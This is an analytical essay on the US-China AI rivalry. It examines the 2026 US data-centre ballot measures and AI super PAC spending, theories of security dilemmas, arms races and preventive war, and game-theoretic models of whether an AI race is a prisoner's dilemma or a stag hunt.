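$$\frac{13/b}{2/(1-b)} = 6.5 \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

If half of the Republicans were boosters, a booster was 6.5 times as likely to lose as a non-booster. The ratio falls to about 2.2 if three-quarters were boosters, and to 1 if 87% were. Newsweek did not publish the share of Republicans who were boosters, but it did publish their average score on data centres. That score, 3.64, is on the booster side of the scale, which suggests that the share was well above zero but does not narrow it down much further. Only two of the losers were non-boosters, so one more or one fewer would also change the ratio considerably.

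The Senate figures are even weaker. Newsweek counted two boosters among five defeated Republican senators, which is 40%, but printed 60%. The higher figure apparently includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received a great deal of AI industry money but has no booster score listed in the article.

Even the right value of *b* would not settle the matter, because the Republicans who lost mostly held marginal seats. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, one of the 13, had won in 2024 by 799 votes. Almost any swing to the Democrats would have unseated her, whatever her views on AI. A fair test would compare AI boosters and sceptics in equally marginal seats.

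Such a swing was likely because the president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, and voters were unhappy about prices and corruption. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from the network's exit poll that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted Republican. For these voters, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

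### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First (not the London pollster) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

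The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, backed by industry opponents of regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

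In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. This is evidence against the theory that voters were judging candidates on AI, because if they had been, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. A swing against the whole party explains why both sets of candidates lost. The networks' spending was also modest compared with the $140 million that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent on advertisements against data centres.

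### Electricity bills or the race with China?

The data-centre votes were probably more about electricity bills than about AI. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio measures for WVXU, said people told her they were already making hard choices about money and feared higher electricity prices. They also mentioned noise, pollution, water and secretive officials.

Their worry about prices has a basis in fact. Ohio belongs to PJM, a grid covering 13 states and Washington, D.C., which holds auctions to set what power stations are paid for being available. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day in the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed roughly $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres. Customers pay for this through their bills, whether or not they use AI.

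CNBC's poll shows how far opinions on local construction can differ from opinions on the AI race with China. A majority of MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home and 40% would oppose one.

Opposition to data centres is about more than electricity, however. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Data centres are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can vote against. Some of those who voted no were presumably objecting to AI itself, though the ballots did not record their reasons.

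The data-centre fight also shows the limits of a leader's influence over his supporters. In August Trump wrote that communities could only reject data centres if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". About half of Republicans opposed new ones anyway. His supporters are much closer to him on slowing down AI, where few people have experience of their own. The polls cannot show whether they are following him on this or already agreed with him.

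### What opinion has changed

Public opinion has had its clearest effect on where companies can build data centers. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the election, according to a headline (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, admitted afterwards that there were "a lot of questions" about the state's attractiveness (WOWO, *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*). Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, and companies can move others to friendlier states or abroad.

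State policy is starting to follow. Texas, under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said it would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but campaigners found that it was still issuing some. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, has promised a moratorium, and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed one with conditions. A campaign group also wants Ohioans to vote in 2027 on a constitutional ban on large data centres. It needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last election for governor, so November's record turnout has raised the number it must collect (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

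Candidates changed their positions before they lost, as Adams and his colleagues would predict. Abbott turned against new permits only a year after he had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development. Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, sponsored legislation to stop data centres from raising other customers' bills, but it failed and he lost his election. Even Trump now says that developers should compensate communities and supply their own electricity.

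These changes could affect the competition with China without any change in foreign policy. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a forecast cited by Reuters. A strict moratorium there would worsen the shortage of power and sites that already slows American companies. The effect would be smaller if developers moved to other states. Hinojosa also still has to turn her promise into law.

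There is little sign that public opinion has changed federal policy towards China. The new rule on renting chips took effect 16 days after the election, too soon to be a response to it, and chip exports were not a major campaign issue. Trump still refuses to slow AI development, although 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll.

The research by Lee, Moretti and Butler suggests why the election changed so little here. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and the average Democrat were far apart on data centres, at 3.64 and 1.97, but close together on national security, regulation, safety and jobs. A voter who wanted fewer data centres could usually find a candidate who agreed, but one who wanted a different policy towards China often could not.

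Audience costs have not constrained Trump much either. During the rare-earth dispute of October 2025, he threatened China with an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software, then dropped both in the truce. His supporters could call that a success, since China gave ground too. A president who had promised never to slow AI development could probably reverse himself with as little political damage. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 experiment that voters punish a president less for backing down if he says new information changed his mind. Trump's own voters are also slightly in favour of a pause, so many of them would welcome the change.

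## What do theories of rivalry predict about AI?

Biden and Trump both tried to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and voters have barely affected that aim. Many scholars of international relations would expect this, because they trace rivalry more to states' circumstances than to their leaders. Their theories give good reasons to expect a costly, suspicious competition over AI, but weaker reasons to expect a war. One theory suggests that the country with the best model may not gain the most from it.

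### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis set out the standard version of the security dilemma in a 1978 article. States have no world government to protect them, so they arm themselves. But many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and the others respond in kind. As a result, two countries that only want to be left alone can become dangerous rivals.

This fits military AI better than the phrase "arms race" does, according to Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre, a former soldier, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He compares AI with poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage.

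Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend (the offence-defence balance) and on whether a state can tell if its rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

| | Rivals can tell attack from defence | Rivals cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Some suspicion, but states can be secure at the same time |
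| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and aggressors give some warning | Most dangerous: even a peaceful state has reason to strike first |

Stephen Van Evera argued in 1998 that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and that the more urgent problem is governments that wrongly believe it is easy. In 1914, many Europeans wrongly expected attackers to win quickly, as Prussia had won in the 1860s and 1870s.

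In cyberspace, attackers seem to have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could change that. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *f*. The attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender has not. On average, their number is

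$$N f (1 - f)$$

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find a tenth of them, the attacker has 9 to use. That number rises to 25 if each side finds half, and falls back to 9 if each finds nine-tenths. Very good AI tools would therefore favour defenders, as long as the defenders have them too and install the repairs. Many hospitals and water companies are slow to install them. Attack is also very hard to tell from defence, because a tool that finds flaws works the same way whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. For now, cyber tools probably belong in the most dangerous part of the table.

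Autonomous weapons look somewhat safer. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said drones seemed to be making the front lines in Ukraine more static, because neither army could gather forces for an assault without being seen. That helps defenders, but he expects swarms that coordinate attacks from several directions to become possible over the next few decades. Rivals can judge some of a drone's purpose from its range, but they cannot see its software, which an update can change. A short-range drone on a Taiwanese beach, for example, cannot reach mainland China.

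Speed could make autonomous weapons much more dangerous. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side has reason to take people out of its decisions too, even if the machines make bad decisions. Automated trading has caused sudden crashes in stock markets, and regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that nobody can halt a war this way.

General models are the hardest case because the same model can schedule operations for a hospital or plan a cyber-attack, so a rival who sees it learns very little about how it will be used. Nobody knows whether more capable models would favour attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Such a shield, though defensive, would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. The political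 scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a rival's countermeasures. Still, a government that feared a disarming strike might be quick to attack in a crisis, whether or not such a strike was possible.

The security dilemma explains a good deal of the competition, including China's greater urgency about making its own chips after the American export controls of 2022. But it assumes that both states would be content with security. Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* describes Jervis's later argument that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. The assumption is also doubtful today, because China wants Taiwan and Trump says he wants dominance. Reassurance could make the rivalry less dangerous but would not end it.

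*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage and worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle. If attackers have a large advantage now, AI tools that help defenders only a little could therefore leave both states worse off.

### Is this an arms race?

In 1979, Michael Wallace gave a strict definition of an arms race. Two or more countries must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. They must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign policies. He put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10% and as much as 25%.

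Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and foreign policy, but he thinks AI does not meet the condition about spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In 2025 he told Rodriguez that the share was about 1%, and called the rivalry an "adoption competition" over which armed forces could learn to use AI well.

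These figures are good evidence that AI was not driving an arms race at the time. But Wallace's test measures how fast total military spending grows, and a small share of the budget can grow quickly.

The American budget has since become a closer case. In April 2026 the administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in the fiscal year beginning that October, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Part of that increase is relabelling, because the Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the new request brought together all its work on unmanned systems. DefenseScoop (2026) makes a fairer comparison, in which the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems rose fourfold, from $13.4 billion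 to $53.6 billion.

Congress will probably not provide most of that money. The $53.6 billion was part of a separate $350 billion package, which also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Republicans planned to pass the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senator Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no such bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill*. Republicans also lose control of both houses in January. The Senate committee's regular defence bill gives the autonomous warfare group an extra $3 billion. The House committee's version gives it $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending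 Bill*.

Without the package, the request falls to about $1.15 trillion. The previous year's budget was about $1.5 trillion divided by 1.42, so growth would be

$$\frac{1.15}{1.5 / 1.42} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

before inflation. The United States would therefore pass Wallace's spending test easily with the package but narrowly fail it without. Most of the extra money is not for AI, either. The Senate bill provides $47.2 billion to buy munitions faster and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee calls its total the largest annual discretionary defence budget in American history after inflation. It also notes that the total is only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

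China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025. Foreign analysts think actual spending is higher, and nobody outside China has a reliable figure for what its armed forces spend on AI. On this evidence, the two countries are in a military competition that could become an arms race but does not yet meet Wallace's definition.

It is also unclear how much an arms race would raise the risk of war. Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes in which the countries had been in an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl showed in 1983 that much of this result came from Wallace's method, which counted the First World War many times, once for each pair of countries. After corrections, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a military build-up by both sides led to war. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley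 and Diehl found that arms races were linked to war mainly between long-standing rivals.

Military AI could cause serious harm even without an arms race. Scharre worries that armed forces will rush systems into use before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Fear of China could probably do more harm than a funding deadline did.

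### Preventive war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One reason is that they disagree about who would win, since each has an incentive to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths. AI could make this problem worse, as Scharre doubts that governments could compare the software of two drone swarms without fighting. Better surveillance could still help by revealing military preparations, as American satellites did before Russia invaded Ukraine.

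The other reason is a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger would like to promise its weakening rival not to exploit its future strength, and the rival would like to accept. But both know the promise would be worthless once the balance had changed, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The weakening country may therefore attack while it still can. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can also lead to war when countries bargain over something that affects their future strength. Taiwan's chip factories could be an example.

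A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, and a war would settle the dispute permanently. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning now and *q* later, and war costs it *c*. It discounts each future period by a factor *d*, so the current period accounts for 1 − *d* of the total value. If it attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the current period is everything in dispute, worth 1 − *d*. After that, the rival needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting later, *q* − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks if

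$$p - c > (1 - d) + d(q - c)$$

Take *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, so that attacking now is worth 0.4. If the state's chance of winning will fall to *q* = 0.1, waiting is worth

$$0.1 + 0.9(0.1 - 0.1) = 0.1$$

and it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.45, waiting is worth

$$0.1 + 0.9(0.45 - 0.1) = 0.415$$

and it keeps the peace. In the first case, the rival cannot offer enough today to make up for what it will be able to take tomorrow. In the second, it can. With these numbers, the state tolerates a fall to about 0.43 in one period, but no further.

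A large shift in power is therefore much less dangerous if it happens slowly. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.1 were spread over eight periods, at five percentage points per period, the state would never prefer to attack.

Very high war costs also remove the reason to attack. If *c* is 0.4 or more, attacking is worth at most 0.1, which the state can get by waiting even if it will lose everything afterwards. (When *c* is greater than *q*, the last term in the formula becomes zero, because the state can give up what is in dispute without fighting.) The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed almost anything the United States and China could gain from it.

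That argument is weaker if a state thinks its survival is at stake. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive advantage to threaten another's existence. Suppose the declining state would lose 2 from either war or trampling, twice the value of what is in dispute. If it is certain to be trampled later, attacking is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and waiting is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7, so it attacks.

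But it would have to be very sure. If *r* is the chance of being trampled, and the state would get nothing after the current period even if it escaped, it attacks only when

$$-1.5 > 0.1 - 1.8r, \quad \text{so} \quad r > 0.89$$

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why uncertainty helps keep the peace. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy China. Patell and Guest argue that the United States might therefore need to give its rivals only modest reassurance.

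The United States may struggle to offer even modest reassurance. Patell and Guest conclude that its promise of restraint would be hard to believe if a decisive American lead were certain. A penalty for breaking that promise might deter the country today but look trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its leaders could also change, or become more aggressive as they gained power.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and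 that a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

The sceptics have the better case at present. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, even though attacking would have been much less dangerous before the first Soviet test in 1949 than afterwards. Sabotage is less drastic than war and therefore more tempting, if it would work. The model also covers only one path to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that such models predict that rising states will keep the peace, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the late 1930s and early 1940s.

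### Inventing AI or using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks great powers rise by spreading new technology through their economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he concentrates on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve work in many industries. Their benefits take decades to appear because companies have to reorganise and train people to use the new technology. A country therefore needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

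Ding contrasts this with leading-sector theory, associated with George Modelski and William Thompson. They argue that the country that first dominates new industries earns exceptional profits, which help pay for military power. The argument that AI could give its inventor a decisive strategic advantage goes further, because the inventor would not need a large industry.

Considerable historical evidence supports Ding. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but American factories were better at adopting machine tools and standard parts, and the United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, partly because American companies made more use of computers. Scharre's figures for an earlier period also support Ding. Output per person more than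 doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew by only 7% in Russia, although steam engines were not secret.

A country with worse AI could gain more than the leader by using it more widely. Suppose the leader's AI raises productivity by 30% wherever people use it, but they use it in only a fifth of the economy. The leader's output rises by 6%. If a rival's AI raises productivity by only 25% but is used in two-fifths of its economy, the rival's output rises by 10%.

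China's AI Plus plan looks like an attempt to follow this advice, but Ding does not conclude that China is winning. He argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. China is ahead in adopting industrial robots, but perhaps not generative AI. In Ding's theory, wide use matters more than having the best models, so the chip controls may be hurting China more if they mainly limit how widely Chinese companies can use AI.

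The main objection to Ding's theory is that AI may spread differently from earlier technologies. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s. AI reaches customers through computers they already own, and it may eventually do the work of the engineers who adapt it to each industry. If it also speeds up AI research, the first inventor could pull far ahead before anyone else could catch up. Ding's theory is the best guide if AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use, but a much worse one if AI can do most of the learning and research itself.

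### What would support each theory?

The security dilemma would gain support if reassurance worked, for example if the United States limited a military AI programme in a way China could see and China then slowed one of its own. If China's military plans stayed the same whatever the United States did, ambition would explain them better than fear. US sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China are a poor test, because selling chips to a rival does not show that the seller's own weapons are defensive.

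Arms-race theory would fit better if American and Chinese military spending both grew by more than 10% a year after inflation for several years, and each government justified the increases by citing the other's AI. The next evidence will come from the final American budget and China's budget announcement in March 2027. A large American increase alone would not be enough, particularly if most of it paid for missiles.

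The theory of preventive war predicts that if one country's lead suddenly widens, the country behind might put its forces on alert, threaten its rival's data centres or blockade Taiwan. If China's lag grew from seven months to two years and Beijing responded only by investing more, the theory would look much weaker. In April 2026 two American models showed a large jump in hacking ability, and Xi hosted Trump in Beijing the following month. That is only slight evidence against the theory, because neither model came close to giving the United States a decisive advantage.

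Ding's theory would gain support if the country that used AI most widely benefited most over a decade or more, even if its best models were slightly worse than its rivals'. It also predicts rising productivity in ordinary businesses such as shops, farms and hospitals. Theories that favour the first inventor would gain support if the country with the best models pulled ahead within two or three years, while most businesses everywhere were still barely using AI.

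## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if governments think that losing control of superintelligence is unlikely, or not much worse than losing to a rival. If they fear losing control more than that, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and mistrust keeps them racing. Nobody can measure the risk, so the answer depends heavily on what leaders believe about it.

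### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both suspects therefore betray, although both would be better off if they had stayed silent.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. A hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Both prefer the stag, but either will chase a hare if he doubts the other will wait. The game has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), one where both wait for the stag and one where both chase hares. In each, neither hunter gains by changing only his own choice. Writers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

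The right policy depends on which game the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a convincing promise to hold back only makes it easier for the rival to win, so states have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties that make racing worse than holding back. In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may reject a deal that would have lasted, while one that makes the opposite mistake trusts a rival that would gain by cheating.

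### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability *s*, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

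When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors and more enmity raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. If two bitter rivals know each other's capability, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it sets its safety level at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether the race is close, so they have less reason to take risks.

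More knowledge can sometimes make disaster less likely. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know everything and 56% if each knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take risks without knowing whether they need to. The model covers knowledge of how far a rival has got, but not knowledge that a rival has stopped, because no team has the option of stopping. Enmity also limits how much worse a disaster can be than a rival's victory, and at *e* = 1 the two are equally bad.

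### The four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let catastrophe be much worse than losing. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and the best choice depends on four things:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 0 if a safe loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the loser gets nothing
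- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far the more capable state can count on winning.

If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win.

Different values of the four variables produce four "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. Trust is the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause without needing reassurance. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

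The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The thresholds follow from the assumptions, but Roussel and colleagues misleadingly describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas one of the states always builds it, so the variable measures how much the outcome of the race depends on luck.

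### A worked example

A simplified version of this model, with two equally capable states, shows where one game turns into the other. In this version, the numbers are illustrative. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

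If both pause, each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A lone racer can expect

$$0.9 \times (0.85 - 0.15C) = 0.765 - 0.135C$$

A state that pauses alone wins safely a tenth of the time and otherwise depends on how its rival's gamble turns out:

$$0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.15C = 0.1 - 0.135C$$

If both race, each has half of the 85% chance of a safe win, and both share the full risk:

$$0.5 \times 0.85 - 0.15C = 0.425 - 0.15C$$

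A state's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Racing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

$$0.765 - 0.135C > 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad C < \frac{0.265}{0.135} \approx 2$$

and the better reply to a rival that races if

$$0.425 - 0.15C > 0.1 - 0.135C, \quad \text{so} \quad C < \frac{0.325}{0.015} \approx 22$$

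Below about 2, racing is the dominant strategy and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 2 and 22, they are in a stag hunt. Above about 22, pausing is the dominant strategy.

The second threshold is so high because joining a race adds little to the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 13.5% if only the rival races and 15% if both do, but joining raises the state's own chance of a safe win from 10% to 42.5%.

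The thresholds are sensitive to how much speed a state gains by cutting safety. If a lone racer won 68% of the time instead of 90%, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Nobody has a good estimate of that win rate for real AI development. The value of losing also matters. If a safe loss were worth 0.7 instead of 0, racing would not be the best reply to a pause even with *C* at zero. Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain most from widespread use of a technology implies that losing might be quite tolerable.

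Subversion requires a large lead. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states raced or both paused, and the laggard could raise its chance from 5% to 32% by racing alone. At *C* = 3, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.13 from racing and 0.05 from pausing, so it races. The leader knows this but expects 0.54 from pausing and only 0.36 from racing, so it pauses and accepts that the laggard may overtake it.

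### How much trust would it take?

Many supporters of the AI race see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, because it would be too easy to break away and reach superintelligence first. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them but cannot build a superintelligence without using it, and that a country whose rival had succeeded could not retaliate. He concluded that deterrence would work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

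The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) answers both with a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each side gets 0. A lone builder always gets there first, and then either wins a prize *V* or, with probability *q*, causes a catastrophe that costs *D*. Building alone is a mistake if

$$(1-q)V < qD, \quad \text{so} \quad q > \frac{V}{V + D}$$

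Ash's 50% threshold is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to make the game a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

The cost of losing does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse it would be to lose, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating therefore applies in a stag hunt too.

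In the worked example, at *C* = 3, a state should pause only if it sees at least a 67% chance that its rival will also pause. At *C* = 10, a 14% chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same point more generally: the more dangerous a race would be, the less perfect the checks on an agreement need to be. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. These payoffs assume that cooperation is enormously valuable, so they cannot be used to prove that it is.

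People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and conclude that rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, unless they did not know about it or expected to win themselves. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if the owner lost control of it. And whoever controlled it within the United States could overpower every other American institution, which could threaten the democracy that the race is meant to defend.

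This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it does not show that a state would always hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10% before the United States was willing to stop.

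### One decision or many?

The models so far have each state decide once, though governments and companies revise their plans all the time. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, begin with a single decision and then repeat it. The first country to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost *K*. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance *x* of being first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

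$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > K$$

With *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, an expected loss of 0.4 implies a catastrophe worth about −2.7, close to the threshold of 2 in the worked example. The model assumes the same expected loss whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country never gains by holding back alone. It also includes only two worlds.

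Repetition can help. If both countries knew which round would be the last, they would race in that round, so they would have no reason to hold back in the one before, and cooperation would unravel all the way to the beginning. If they don't know, each can develop AI carefully until the other accelerates and then accelerate for good. Suppose AGI has a probability *a* of arriving in each round, which ends the game. Leaving aside any profits made along the way, the formulas of Abraham and colleagues imply that this threat works if

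$$K > a(0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, the cost needs to exceed only 0.04, a tenth of the earlier figure, but at 50% it has to exceed 0.2. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. Restraint is therefore easiest while AGI is distant and cheating is quick to spot. It is harder when AGI seems close, which is when restraint would matter most.

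Profits made before AGI arrives may make restraint even harder. When AGI is distant, cooperation depends mainly on whether careful development benefits both countries more in the meantime than mutual acceleration does. The money companies make from coding and agent models is a strong reason to doubt that it does. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

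### Who is playing, and for what?

These models usually treat each country as one player with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues admit that American presidents face elections every four years, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies also have their own aims. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that a company can rationally deploy AI it has not properly checked, because it keeps the profit while society bears much of the risk. The Chinese and American governments could therefore both prefer a pause while their companies continued to race.

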